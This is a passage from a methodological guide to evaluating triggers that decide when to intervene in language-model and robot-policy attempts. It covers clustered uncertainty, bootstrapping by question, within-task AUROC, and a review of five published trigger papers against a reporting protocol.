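| False alarms and detections per attempt | Nobody can derive them from rates per step |
| Interventions per attempt | They determine the load on reviewers or on a stronger model |
| Warning time before failure | A correct alarm can come too late |
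| Rescues, damages and net change | Very different trade-offs can give the same net change |
| Cost | Another use of the same resources might gain more |

Vasudev and colleagues report their critic's AUROC on 1,372 held-out "samples", but these come from only 21 test tasks, about 65 per task. The word "sample" alone therefore isn't enough for the first entry.

Rescues and damages need separate rows because a net gain of 42 attempts could come from 42 rescues and no damages or from 300 rescues and 258 damages. In the second case, 258 attempts would have lost a right answer, and the interval around the gain would be nearly four times as wide.

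The share of all failures caught by a given step counts missed failures in its denominator, while an average warning time leaves them out. Suppose the trigger had fired in 60 of the 360 failing attempts by step 10, in 105 by step 20, in 135 by step 30 and in 150 by the end. The shares would be 17%, 29%, 38% and 42%.

### How long attempts dominate a step-level average

Suppose another system stops as soon as it has an answer, so its attempts vary in length. Four of its attempts, each at a different question, fail, and two triggers flag some of the steps in those attempts.

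| Failing attempt | Steps | Flagged by trigger A | Flagged by trigger B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Question 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Question 3 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Question 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of steps flagged | | 69% | 15% |
| Attempts detected | | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Trigger A looks far better when results are counted by step, because one long attempt supplies 100 of the 130 steps. An operator would prefer trigger B, which gives a chance to intervene in three failures instead of one. If the system intervenes only once per attempt, another 89 flags after the first alarm don't help.

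Counting attempts leaves a similar choice between weighting every attempt equally and weighting every question equally. Every question in the running example has eight attempts, so accuracy is the same either way. The detection rate differs, because weighting attempts equally makes a question with eight failing attempts count eight times as much as a question with one.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole hospitals to a treatment. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed a trial of two blood-transfusion policies in six hospitals. Averaging over patients and averaging over hospitals gave estimates more than 10% apart for 5 of 17 outcomes. On a self-rated health score, the policies differed by 4.15 points when averaged over patients and 2.84 when averaged over hospitals. With six hospitals and wide intervals,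 chance may explain some of these gaps. But the two averages measure different effects, and *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus guideline for such trials, includes the weighting in the definition of the effect. For a trigger, weighting by attempt suits an operator who pays per attempt. A developer who wants to weight each question equally can compute the rate within each question and average those rates.

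### The uncertainty of a 3.5-point gain

Score each attempt +1 for a rescue, −1 for damage and 0 for no change. The average of the 1,200 scores is 42/1,200, or 0.035, and their variance is

78/1,200 − 0.035² ≈ 0.0638.

If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be √(0.0638/1,200), or 0.73 points, and the 95% interval would be 3.5 ± 1.4 points. But a check that clears up a misunderstanding in one attempt will often do so in other attempts at the same question. If the scores within a question have correlation ρ and each question has m attempts, the variance of the average grows by the design effect

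1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 8 and ρ = 0.5, this is 4.5. The interval widens by a factor of √4.5 to ±3.0 points, so it runs from 0.5 to 6.5. The 1,200 attempts provide as much information about the gain as 267 independent ones.

| Correlation within a question | Design effect | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.1 to 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 to 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 to 6.5 |
| 1 | 8 | −0.5 to 7.5 |

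The interval includes zero once the correlation exceeds about 0.71. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated office tasks, measured a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot, which gives some support for a value near 0.5. That figure is for outcomes, and changes in outcome may correlate less because a question's difficulty partly cancels when the developer subtracts one outcome from the other.

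The developer doesn't have to guess. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error for paired and clustered results that takes the correlation from the data. With d for an attempt's score, d̄ for the average and n for the number of attempts, it is

SE = (1/n) √( Σ over questions of [ Σ over attempts of (d − d̄) ]² ).

The clustered standard error sums the deviations within each question before squaring, so deviations with the same sign contribute more. Miller found that clustering by passage multiplied the naive standard error by 3.05 on one reading test and by only 1.10 on another. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements such calculations for language-model evaluations.

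Simple arithmetic can also reveal errors in a published interval. Vasudev and colleagues describe their intervals as task-level bootstrap intervals, and they report that one agent succeeded on 57% of 100 questions, with an interval from 55% to 58%. Even 300 independent runs would give a wider interval, about ±5.6 points. The endpoints look like the lowest and highest success rates from the repeated runs, which would show how much the result varies between runs on the same questions but not how much it would vary on new questions.

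More attempts at the same questions add little precision. Doubling the attempts to 16 per question narrows the running example's interval only from ±3.0 to ±2.9 points, while doubling the number of questions narrows it to ±2.1. By Miller's sample-size formula, a developer would need about 230 test questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3.5 points. With 150 questions, the chance is about 62%.

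### The bootstrap over questions

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average. It is more useful for medians, AUROC and rates such as detection, whose denominator varies from question to question. *ClawsBench* resamples tasks, and the same procedure works for the running example:

1. Make one record per question, containing all eight attempts with their alarms and their outcomes with and without the check.
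2. Draw 150 records at random with replacement. If a question comes up twice, treat the copies as two separate questions.
3. Recompute every result from the drawn records, with the threshold still frozen.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each result as its 95% interval.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives each repeated draw a new identifier so that the software can't merge the copies. In comparisons within a question, merging two copies would create pairs between them and count the question four times instead of twice.

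*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) points out that resampling by question changes the interval but not how the estimate is weighted, so the developer has to use the same weights in every draw as in the main result. Some draws may leave a rate undefined, for instance when a small subgroup has no failures. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how misleading context affects language models, excludes such draws only from the intervals for the affected measure.

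### States before and after the intervention

An attempt can fail by giving a wrong answer or by giving no answer, and these failures need different remedies. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, recorded how 2,550 responses ended, separately from whether the answers were right. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of 450 responses to mathematics problems from three Qwen models ran out of tokens before giving an answer, compared with 5 of 300 from two DeepSeek models. None of the 750 responses to multiple-choice science questions ran out. An intervention that lets a model continue would therefore have far more unfinished responses to work on in the Qwen mathematics sample, regardless of how well the intervention works.

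Yang and Hou did not test such an intervention, but they recommend reporting the states before it and the transitions after it. Suppose 40 of the 360 failures in the running example ended without an answer.

| Without the check | Right with it | Wrong with it | No answer with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 822 | 5 | 13 | 840 |
| Wrong | 56 | 262 | 2 | 320 |
| No answer | 4 | 3 | 33 | 40 |
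| Total | 882 | 270 | 48 | 1,200 |

Thirteen of the 18 damaged attempts ended without an answer after the check. The developer might avoid many of these failures by allowing extra steps after a check, but could not learn this from the net gain alone.

The table also shows why the developer can't drop attempts that have no answer. Dropping them from both versions would give accuracies of 72.4% and 76.6%, raising the gain from 3.5 points to 4.2, because the check itself caused some of the missing answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) marks an answer incorrect if its software can't read it, which is the safer rule. A study that excludes runs has to report how many and why, separately for each version. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* reports that one model made 8 invalid submissions out of 900 when answering directly and 207 out of 900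 when working as a code agent, so excluding them would overstate the agent's performance.

A developer who regrades apparent damages should regrade apparent rescues by the same rule, without knowing which version produced each answer, because uneven regrading can change the result. In Yang and Hou's study, the DeepSeek models were 7.9 points less accurate than the Qwen models in mathematics under automatic scoring. After a panel of three language models re-examined answers that the scorer might have wrongly rejected, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead. But the reversal is partly due to the panel examining 70 DeepSeek answers and only 24 from Qwen.

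Yang and Hou bootstrapped by question, keeping all models' responses to a question together. Qwen and DeepSeek differed by 9.2 points in missing answers, with an interval from 5.2 to 13.7. The method is less reliable for rare events. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens removed all five of DeepSeek's missing answers, a change of 1.7 points with an interval from 0.3 to 3.7. That interval excludes zero, but an exact test on the same five cases gives p = 0.0625. When so few answers change, a report should give the counts and an exact test alongside the interval.

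### Pooled and within-task scoring

A trigger may earn a high AUROC just by recognising hard questions, like the memorising classifier described earlier. To check for this, the developer separates the pairs that AUROC compares. Let w be the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same question. Then

A_pooled = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross.

A score that depends only on the question gives every attempt at a question the same value, so all within-question pairs are ties and A_within is exactly 0.5. Suppose, as before, that the model fails 90% of its attempts at a fifth of the questions and 15% at the rest. Then about 1,008 of the 302,400 test pairs are within a question, so w is about 0.33%. Raising A_within from 0.5 to 1 would raise the pooled figure by less than 0.002.

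In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) studied this in public recordings of the same model attempting the same task several times. The two largest collections contain 80,036 attempts at 3,591 programming tasks by three Llama models, and 67,074 attempts at 6,306 tasks by one Qwen model. The researchers trained predictors on some tasks and tested them on others, making each prediction after a fixed number of turns. They also ran EarlyEval, a published system for predicting failures early. The "difficulty oracle" predicts failure using only the task's failure rate.

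| Predictor | Attempts by | When it predicts | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty oracle | Llama | Before the start | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| EarlyEval | Qwen | Before the agent acts | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
| EarlyEval | Qwen | At the end | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |
| Their own | Llama | After 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Their own | Llama | After 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
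| Their own | Llama | After 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Their own | Qwen | After 2 to 20 turns | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |

EarlyEval's within-task AUROC is necessarily 0.500 before the agent acts, because all attempts at a task look identical at that point. A reader could easily mistake the 0.72 reported beside it for an ability to predict failures. Once the agent had acted, within-task AUROC on the Qwen attempts was still only 0.45 to 0.52 through five steps.

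The Llama results show that information about the attempt builds up. More than half of the attempts had ended by turn 20, which could distort the comparison, but the within-task figure also rose among attempts that lasted at least ten turns, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Failures also seemed easier to predict for weaker models. In a third collection, which covers 17 models, the weakest model had a within-task AUROC of 0.832 and the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490. That collection has only 1,000 within-task pairs, about 59 per model, so the figures for individual models are very uncertain.

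Within-task AUROC uses only tasks with both successes and failures, which were 22% of the model–task combinations for Llama and 28% for Qwen. It therefore doesn't measure how well a trigger handles tasks the agent always fails.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same gap in a reasoning model. A probe on the hidden states of the first four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On 22 problems with 256 attempts each, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527). Bulut also points out that a dataset with one attempt per problem has no within-problem pairs, so its AUROC can't show whether a score reflects anything about the attempt itself. In that case, the developer should compare the trigger with a classifier that sees only the question. In Bulut's test, adding early signals to such a classifier raised AUROC by 0.026, but the interval ran from −0.054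 to +0.167, which does not rule out a moderate benefit.

### When difficulty is enough

Knowing which tasks are hard is enough for decisions about whole tasks, such as which model to use, how many attempts to allow, or whether to give the task to a person from the start. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded attempts at 500 tasks with a budget of 2 million tokens. Working through the tasks in turn solved 53. Choosing tasks using another model's success rates solved 162, close to the 173 possible when knowing the success rates perfectly. The method also used each task's average token use, calculated from the full recordings, which a developer wouldn't have for new tasks.

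Stopping individual attempts was less useful. Adding a monitor that could abort an attempt after five turns changed the number of solved tasks by −4.2 to −0.6, and every interval included zero. In simulations, aborting helped only once the monitor's within-task AUROC reached 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. These figures apply to aborting attempts in one replayed collection. An intervention that rescues many attempts and rarely harms any could help even with a weaker trigger.

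Question difficulty can also help choose which attempts to check midway, although it can't show which of two attempts at the same question to stop. Suppose the developer in the running example could identify the 30 hardest test questions and ordered a check in all 240 attempts at them. At a failure rate of 90%, 216 of these attempts would fail without a check. With the same rescue and damage rates as before, the checks would gain 6.8 points, almost twice the trigger's 3.5. Real classifiers recognise hard questions less reliably, and a check may rescue fewer attempts at questions beyond the model's ability. But the calculation shows why a report needs a question-only control, which makes the same number of checks in attempts chosen from the question alone.

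### Other thresholds, comparisons and subgroups

Readers with other costs will want to see other operating points. The developer can set further thresholds on the development data and report their rates from a replay:

| False-alarm limit in development | False alarms in test | Detections in test | Attempts with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46 of 840 (5.5%) | 101 of 360 (28%) | 147 |
| 10% (main result) | 90 of 840 (10.7%) | 150 of 360 (42%) | 240 |
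| 20% | 172 of 840 (20.5%) | 212 of 360 (59%) | 384 |

Moving from the 10% limit to the 20% limit adds alarms in 144 attempts, 62 of which would fail. This 43% failure rate is above the break-even point of 33%, so the looser threshold might gain about eight more successes, though a live run is needed to test this prediction.

A report should also separate its main comparisons from exploratory ones. *MisleadQA* names two primary comparisons, gives them 97.5% intervals so that the pair has an error rate of at most 5%, and labels everything else exploratory. *ClawsBench* applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction to 45 comparisons among six models. The best model completed 63% of tasks and the weakest 39% (p = 0.006). Even this difference was not significant after the correction, which requires the smallest of 45 p-values to be below about 0.001.

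Most subgroups are too small to interpret individually. If the 150 questions fall into five topics of 30, each topic's gain has an interval of about ±6.8 points. Even if the true gain were 3.5 points in every topic, there would be a 57% chance of measuring a loss in at least one. The developer should choose the subgroups before the test, give the number of questions in each, and test whether the gains differ between subgroups instead of listing those where the gain is significant.

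### A completed report for the running example

For this report, suppose each attempt uses 12,000 tokens and each check adds 900. The intervals come from the bootstrap over questions.

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Test data | 150 questions, 1,200 attempts, 48,000 steps; no question shared with training or development |
| Trigger | Fires at most once per attempt, at the first score of 0.68 or more |
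| Choice of threshold | 10% false-alarm limit on 560 good attempts at 100 development questions, frozen before the test |
| False alarms | 90 of 840 good attempts, 10.7% (8% to 14%) |
| Detections | 150 of 360 failing attempts, 41.7% (34% to 49%) |
| Interventions | 240, or 0.2 per attempt |
| Failures caught by steps 10, 20, 30 and 40 | 17%, 29%, 38%, 42% |
| AUROC of the highest score | Pooled 0.75 (0.69 to 0.81); within question 0.61 (0.56 to 0.66), from 104 questions with both outcomes |
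| Outcomes | 60 rescues, 18 damages; accuracy from 70.0% to 73.5% |
| Primary: gain over no checks | +3.5 points (0.5 to 6.5), p = 0.024 |
| Primary: gain over 240 random checks | +3.9 points (−0.2 to 8.0), p = 0.06 |
| Exploratory: gain over 240 checks chosen from the question alone | +0.6 points (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Cost | 216,000 extra tokens (1.5%), about 5,100 per additional success |
| Missing answers and exclusions | 40 attempts without an answer before and 48 after, all counted as failures; no exclusions |

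With two primary comparisons, the Holm–Bonferroni correction requires the smaller p-value to be below 0.025 and the other to be below 0.05. The gain over no checks narrowly passes, but the gain over random checks doesn't. The developer can therefore claim that the trigger and the check together improve accuracy on new questions of this kind. To claim that the trigger also chooses the right attempts to check, the developer needs more test questions. Repeating the random control with several draws would also help, because much of the uncertainty in that comparison comes from the control.

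## Judging published trigger results against the protocol

Few papers give all the entries in the running example's report. A reviewer usually has to piece them together from the methods, table captions and appendices, because abstracts tend to include the best number but not how the researchers got it.

### Six questions in order

1. When does the trigger decide? The paper should name a step or token at which the intervention can still help.
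2. What does it read? Every input must exist at that moment in real use, and not only in the benchmark's files.
3. Who chose the threshold, and on what data? A caption such as "best over tested thresholds" usually means that the test data decided.
4. Which units did the researchers hold out? Separate runs are not enough if they start from the same question or scene.
5. Did they run the intervention? If so, the controls determine what the result can show.
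6. What claim remains? The reviewer should write it in one sentence that names the system and the data, then compare it with the abstract.

The order saves work, because if a trigger reads the final answer, it doesn't matter how carefully the developer chose its threshold. When a paper fails a requirement, its claim becomes narrower. When a paper gives too little information to tell whether it meets a requirement, the reviewer should ask its authors, who may have met the requirement without reporting it.

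### A threshold swept on the test questions

In the collaborative decoding system of Trivedi and colleagues, the trigger decides after each token whether the larger model should add a passage to the small model's solution. Its 85 features are the current length and seven summaries (such as the mean and slope) of each of 12 measures of the small model's confidence. All 85 come from the prefix, so the answers to the first two questions are satisfactory.

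One reservation is that the score was fitted only to attempts in which the small model worked alone, whereas after the first call a live attempt also contains the larger model's text. In the main result for Llama 1B, the trigger made 2.27 calls per question on average, so at least 56% of its calls came after the first, from prefixes of a kind absent from the training data.

The threshold is a bigger problem. The default is 0.5, but the main results use the best of the thresholds tested, and the paper doesn't mention separate data for choosing it. It does report results for all 15 combinations of an early and a late threshold, with passages of up to 96 tokens, so readers can work out how much the choice matters.

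| Small model | Best fixed schedule | Threshold of 0.5 throughout | Best of the 15 | Worst of the 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 86.5% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 86.0% |
| Llama 1B | 75.0% | 86.0% | 90.0% | 73.0% |

For each model, 14 of the 15 combinations beat the best fixed schedule. With the default threshold, the gains are 4.3 and 11.0 points, compared with 5.3 and 13.8 in the paper's main results, so choosing the threshold on the test questions accounts for only part of the gains. The trigger also used more of the larger model's text than the best schedule did (195 tokens per question against 91 for Llama). Against fixed schedules interpolated to the same token use, it did better in 13 of 21 settings for Llama and 16 of 21 for Qwen.

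It is harder to tell whether the score was tested on questions that weren't used to fit it. The paper reports 200 questions for each of these results, but its main figure for Llama, 88.8%, can't come from 200 questions, since 177 right answers give 88.5% and 178 give 89.0%. It matches 355 right answers out of 400, and the other main figures for these two models also fit 400. The calibration set, which was used to fit the score, has 400 examples too. That may be a coincidence, but a reviewer should ask whether the test and calibration sets are the same.

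The harder test set, MATH-500, raises a similar question because it contains only 500 problems. If the 400 calibration problems came from it, at least 100 of the 200 test problems were among them. The calibration problems may instead have come from the larger collection that MATH-500 was drawn from, in which case overlap is not a concern.

The paper ran the intervention and compared it with the small model alone, the larger model alone and fixed schedules, but not with calls at random points. The larger model alone scored 93.8% in 6.8 seconds per question, while the trigger scored 88.8% in 7.8 seconds. The trigger saved 29% of the larger model's tokens but no time, and the paper attributes the lack of time savings to repeated calls to a remote service.

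The paper also proposes a rule for when to use the method. One of its two conditions is an AUC of at least 0.70 after 128 tokens. The rule comes from the same results it is supposed to explain, and it doesn't fit them well. The trigger beat the best schedule in eight combinations of models and mathematics problems, and this condition would reject five of them, including the one with the largest gain.

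The evidence supports, at most, the claim that calling the larger model when the score is high beats fixed schedules on school arithmetic at nearly every threshold tried. The size of the gain on new questions depends on where the calibration examples came from.

### Steering at uncertain tokens

In *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) use a trigger that fires at single tokens. Before a language model writes each token, the system computes the entropy of the model's predictions. If the entropy is above a threshold, the system makes a small change to the model's hidden state and computes the prediction again. The direction of the change comes from a probe trained on the model's own entropies from solutions to 100 training problems. The trigger's features meet the protocol because the entropy is available when the trigger uses it.

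The results cover three models and two sets of mathematics problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model is the development model, used to choose the settings.

| Model | Test set | Change in accuracy | Rescues | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | MATH-500 | +1.80 points | 16 | 7 |
| Qwen 1.5B | GSM8K | +0.53 | 23 | 16 |
| Llama 8B | MATH-500 | +1.20 | 17 | 11 |
| Llama 8B | GSM8K | −0.30 | 18 | 22 |
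| Qwen 7B | MATH-500 | +0.80 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen 7B | GSM8K | +0.23 | 6 | 3 |

Zhang and colleagues state that they used the development model to choose the size of the change by its accuracy on these two test sets. Over all six rows there are 88 rescues and 63 damages, for which they report p = 0.050, and they note that this test ignores the overlap in questions between models. Without the development model, 49 rescues and 40 damages remain. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 40% of the time.

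They also write that no test label influenced the settings for the other two models. But all three models answered the same test questions, and the answers to those questions did influence the size of the change. The effect is probably small, because they chose among only four sizes.

Their best evidence for the choice of tokens is a comparison on MATH-500 with the development model. Changes of about the same size at paragraph breaks, which are about as numerous as the uncertain tokens, lowered accuracy by 0.40 points. Changes at every token lowered it by 0.20 points. This is a useful control for timing, although they had chosen the size of the change on the same questions. The evidence supports a modest gain on the development model but does not establish whether the other two models benefit.

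### Calibration on unlabelled test inputs

Reviewers could reasonably disagree about the threshold for the other two models. The development model's threshold is an entropy of 1, but entropy is on a different scale in each model. At that threshold, 69% of Llama's solutions to MATH-500 would have had at least 25 uncertain tokens, compared with about 10% of the development model's.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ran each new model on the test questions without steering and counted the uncertain tokens in every solution at several thresholds. They sorted the solutions into three groups (up to 10 uncertain tokens, 11 to 24, and 25 or more) and chose the threshold whose group proportions best matched the development model's. For Llama on MATH-500, the chosen threshold was 2.0, which put 71%, 22% and 7% of solutions in the three groups, close to the target of 72%, 18% and 10%.

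One defence of this procedure is that it uses no correct answers. It therefore can't inflate a result the way tuning on labels does, by choosing a threshold because it happened to rescue many test questions. The procedure also sets only one number, from a short list.

The procedure needs the deployment inputs in advance, but a service that answers questions as they arrive can't count uncertain tokens in solutions to questions it hasn't received. The procedure also makes the number of interventions on the test set match the target by design, so the results can't show how far that number would drift on new inputs, which an operator with a fixed budget needs to know.

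Whether the objection matters depends on the use. A company that wants to process 10,000 stored documents overnight has all its inputs before it starts, so calibrating on them is part of the system it would run. This requires an unsteered run on every document first, and the report should include that compute. For a live service, the threshold fails the protocol's requirement as written, though this fault is less serious than tuning on answers.

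Zhang and colleagues could easily have set the threshold on training data instead. To train the probes, they had already generated each model's solutions to 100 training problems per dataset and recorded the entropy at every token. With 100 solutions, a share of 72% has a standard error of √(0.72 × 0.28 / 100), or 4.5 percentage points. For Llama on MATH-500, raising the threshold from 1.9 to 2.0 raises the share of solutions in the first group from 65% to 71%. If the training problems resemble the test problems, the threshold would probably have been within 0.1 or 0.2 of the one they used.

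We don't know how much that would have changed Llama's accuracy. On the development model, accuracy rose by 1.80 points with a threshold of 1 but by only 0.20 with a threshold of 1.39, and it fell by 1.00 point with a threshold of 0.69. Much of that variation may be noise, but it is still a reason to choose the threshold without using the test inputs.

Matching the three groups didn't equalize how many tokens the system changed either. On MATH-500, it changed an average of 9 per solution for the development model and 100 for Qwen 7B. Most of the extra changes came from 13 solutions that ran to the length limit, some of them repeating themselves. The third group has no upper limit, so solutions with 25 and 2,000 uncertain tokens count the same.

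A researcher who has only test inputs can still do better than calibrating the threshold on all of them. They can set it on half of the questions and report results on the other half, or process the questions in order and set each threshold using only earlier questions, as a live service could.

### Warnings tested on repeated starting scenes

For the next trigger, Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, recorded the internal activations of OpenVLA, a model that controls robots. They used five simulated tasks with 20 episodes each. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle reduced successes from 57 of 100 episodes to 17.

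They then fitted a linear probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. In failed episodes with the covered camera, its AUROC was 0.972, compared with 0.496 for a baseline that measures how much the robot's actions vary when the image is slightly disturbed. Without refitting, the probe reached 0.689 on failed episodes with a shaking camera.

The probe reads one activation vector per step and needs nothing from later steps. But the evidence is insufficient because the fitting and evaluation runs used the same tasks, starting scenes and random seed. Mahato and Ren write that a held-out analysis must keep each episode on one side of the split between fitting and evaluation data, and that even this would not be enough if a second run recreates the same episode. A valid test would need new starting scenes or seeds.

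The AUROC also measures performance on an easier task than an operator faces, because it compares steps within episodes already known to have failed. If a failed episode triggers none of the study's error detectors, its logged failure time is the time limit, so the 16 steps up to the limit count as "before failure". A step counter would rank those steps perfectly. The paper acknowledges that the probe may respond to progress through the task, but it doesn't test a step counter as a baseline.

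Another weakness of the labels is that the logger deletes a drop if the robot later succeeds, so whether a step counts as "before failure" depends on how the episode ends. Labels can legitimately use the outcome, but here a correct warning about a drop counts as a mistake whenever the robot recovers. Nobody has checked the logged failure times by hand.

The warning threshold is the 95th percentile of the score across all steps in runs with a clear camera. A warning starts after two consecutive steps above the threshold. On those runs, the probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per episode, although warnings were active in only 2.63% of steps. According to the table's caption, the threshold was set on the same runs, so these figures check the calibration but don't estimate how the probe would perform on new episodes.

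The table doesn't separate the episodes by outcome, so its average of 3.32 warnings per clear-camera episode isn't a false-alarm rate. Clear-camera episodes can fail, and 43 of 100 did in the main runs. If the warning runs had a similar failure rate and every warning came in a failed episode, there would have been an average of 7.7 warnings per failed episode and no false alarms.

In the study's exploratory interventions, the system sent a dummy action, repeated the last action or stopped the episode when a warning was active. The tables for these runs contain warning counts, lead times and AUROC but no success rates, so they don't show whether any response helped. With the covered camera and the dummy action, the lead time was 182 steps, about twelve times the 15-step window that counts as "before failure" in the evaluation. A lead time that long could come from useful early warnings or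 from warnings at random points in a long episode.

Mahato and Ren claim only what their data support, which is that, in these runs, the model's activations shortly before a logged failure differ from those earlier in the same episodes. They describe this result as retrospective separability, and one of their tables compares each part of the recorded study with what a held-out test would require.

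### Timing and message changed together

*Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning* ran its intervention live, and the difficulty is in the comparison. The questions come from a benchmark for social bias. Each scenario has an ambiguous version, where the right answer is that there isn't enough information, and a version with enough evidence to decide. After each reasoning step, a judge model rates how far the step relies on a stereotype, which gives a score b between 0 and 1. The trigger adds up the scores with the rule

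S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + b_t − k)

and fires when S_t exceeds h. With k = 0.4 and h = 0.6, two steps with a score of 1 give sums of 0.6 and 1.2, so the trigger fires after the second.

When it fires, the system inserts a message that names the suspected stereotype problem. The fixed schedule inserts a general request to check for unsupported assumptions. For gpt-4o-mini, on 252 questions with enough evidence, the paper has results for two of the four possible combinations:

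| | General message | Targeted message |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 82.9% | not run |
| When the trigger fires | not run | 90.1% |

The 7.2-point difference could come from better timing, the better message or both. The paper states this limitation. Running the two missing combinations would separate the effects. A further test on a small Qwen model, using schedules of different frequency, matches the number of interventions but still uses different messages.

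The comparison with no intervention is less favourable. Without any message, gpt-4o-mini answered 92.1% of these questions correctly. Over the 504 questions in both versions, the percentages correspond to 469 right answers without intervention, 467 with the trigger, and 462 when an independent model did the judging. The trigger does recover most of the accuracy lost under the fixed schedule, as the abstract states, but not intervening would have avoided the loss.

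A second version of the trigger, for models whose output probabilities are available, fails the question about inputs. Its score is the probability of the stereotyped answer minus the probability of "not enough information". The system identifies the stereotyped answer from the benchmark's labels. A user's question has no such label, so a deployed system would need another model to predict it.

This score also works poorly when the evidence supports the stereotyped answer. Across six models, the second version turned 3,112 right answers into wrong ones on questions with enough evidence and corrected 761 wrong ones. The paper acknowledges that better timing can't fix a score that measures the wrong thing.

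The paper's threshold procedure is better than those in most trigger papers. For every candidate setting, the researchers generated new attempts on calibration questions instead of replaying recorded ones, then checked the best setting on separate validation questions. They did this for one model, Qwen 7B. For the judge-based trigger, the selected setting scored 81.7% on the validation questions with enough evidence and the default scored 81.0%, a difference of two questions. The paper doesn't specify which setting the gpt-4o-mini runs used.

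Accuracy leaves out attempts that ended without an answer, but the paper reports these separately and shows the effect of excluding them. For one reasoning model, counting them as wrong would increase the second version's loss on questions with enough evidence from 0.1 to 2.3 points.

The results support the claim that, for gpt-4o-mini, the judge-based trigger with its targeted message does less harm than scheduled general reminders when the question contains enough evidence.

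### Three thresholds and labels made by a model

*DreamAvoid*, the robot trigger described in the section on thresholds, comes closest to meeting the requirement for held-out samples, because its timing results come from 80 held-out videos. At a threshold of 0.5, it detected 76 of the 80 phases. If the videos are independent, the exact 95% interval for the detection rate is 88% to 99%.

Reporting the results for all three thresholds shows the trade-off between missed phases and extra interventions. But an operator who picks 0.5 because it looks best in these results has chosen it on the test videos. The 95% detection rate is then slightly optimistic, and a fair estimate would need new videos.

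The reference timings, which came from a language model, are a greater concern. There were only four misses at 0.5, and all of them could be labelling errors if the model misplaced the critical phase in those videos. Labelling errors could also make the trigger look better than it is, if it and the labelling model tend to get the same scenes wrong. Two people could resolve much of this uncertainty by marking the critical phase in a random sample of the videos without seeing the reference timings or the trigger's output.

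The supported claim is about timing only. On these videos, the trigger mostly agrees with a language model about when the critical phase occurs.

### The five papers compared

| Paper | Inputs exist in time | Threshold fixed without test data | Held-out samples | Intervention run | Strongest supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivedi and colleagues | Yes | No, best of a sweep on the test questions | Unclear whether calibration and test questions differ | Yes, without a random control | On school arithmetic, the trigger beats fixed schedules at nearly every threshold tried |
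| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No, two models' thresholds use unlabelled test inputs | Yes for the probe, but test answers influenced the size of the change | Yes, with a control for timing | A modest gain on the development model |
| Mahato and Ren | Yes | Not tested, since the warning counts reuse the calibration runs | No, starting scenes and seed repeat | Exploratory, without success rates | Activations differ shortly before logged failures in these runs |
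| *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning* | Yes with a judge; the other version needs a benchmark label | Yes for one model, unclear for gpt-4o-mini | Yes for one model's calibration, unclear for gpt-4o-mini | Yes, but timing and message change together | Less harm than scheduled general reminders when the evidence is sufficient |
| *DreamAvoid* | Yes, if each score uses only earlier frames | Three thresholds shown on the test videos | Yes, 80 videos | Not in the video test | Timing mostly agrees with a language model's labels |
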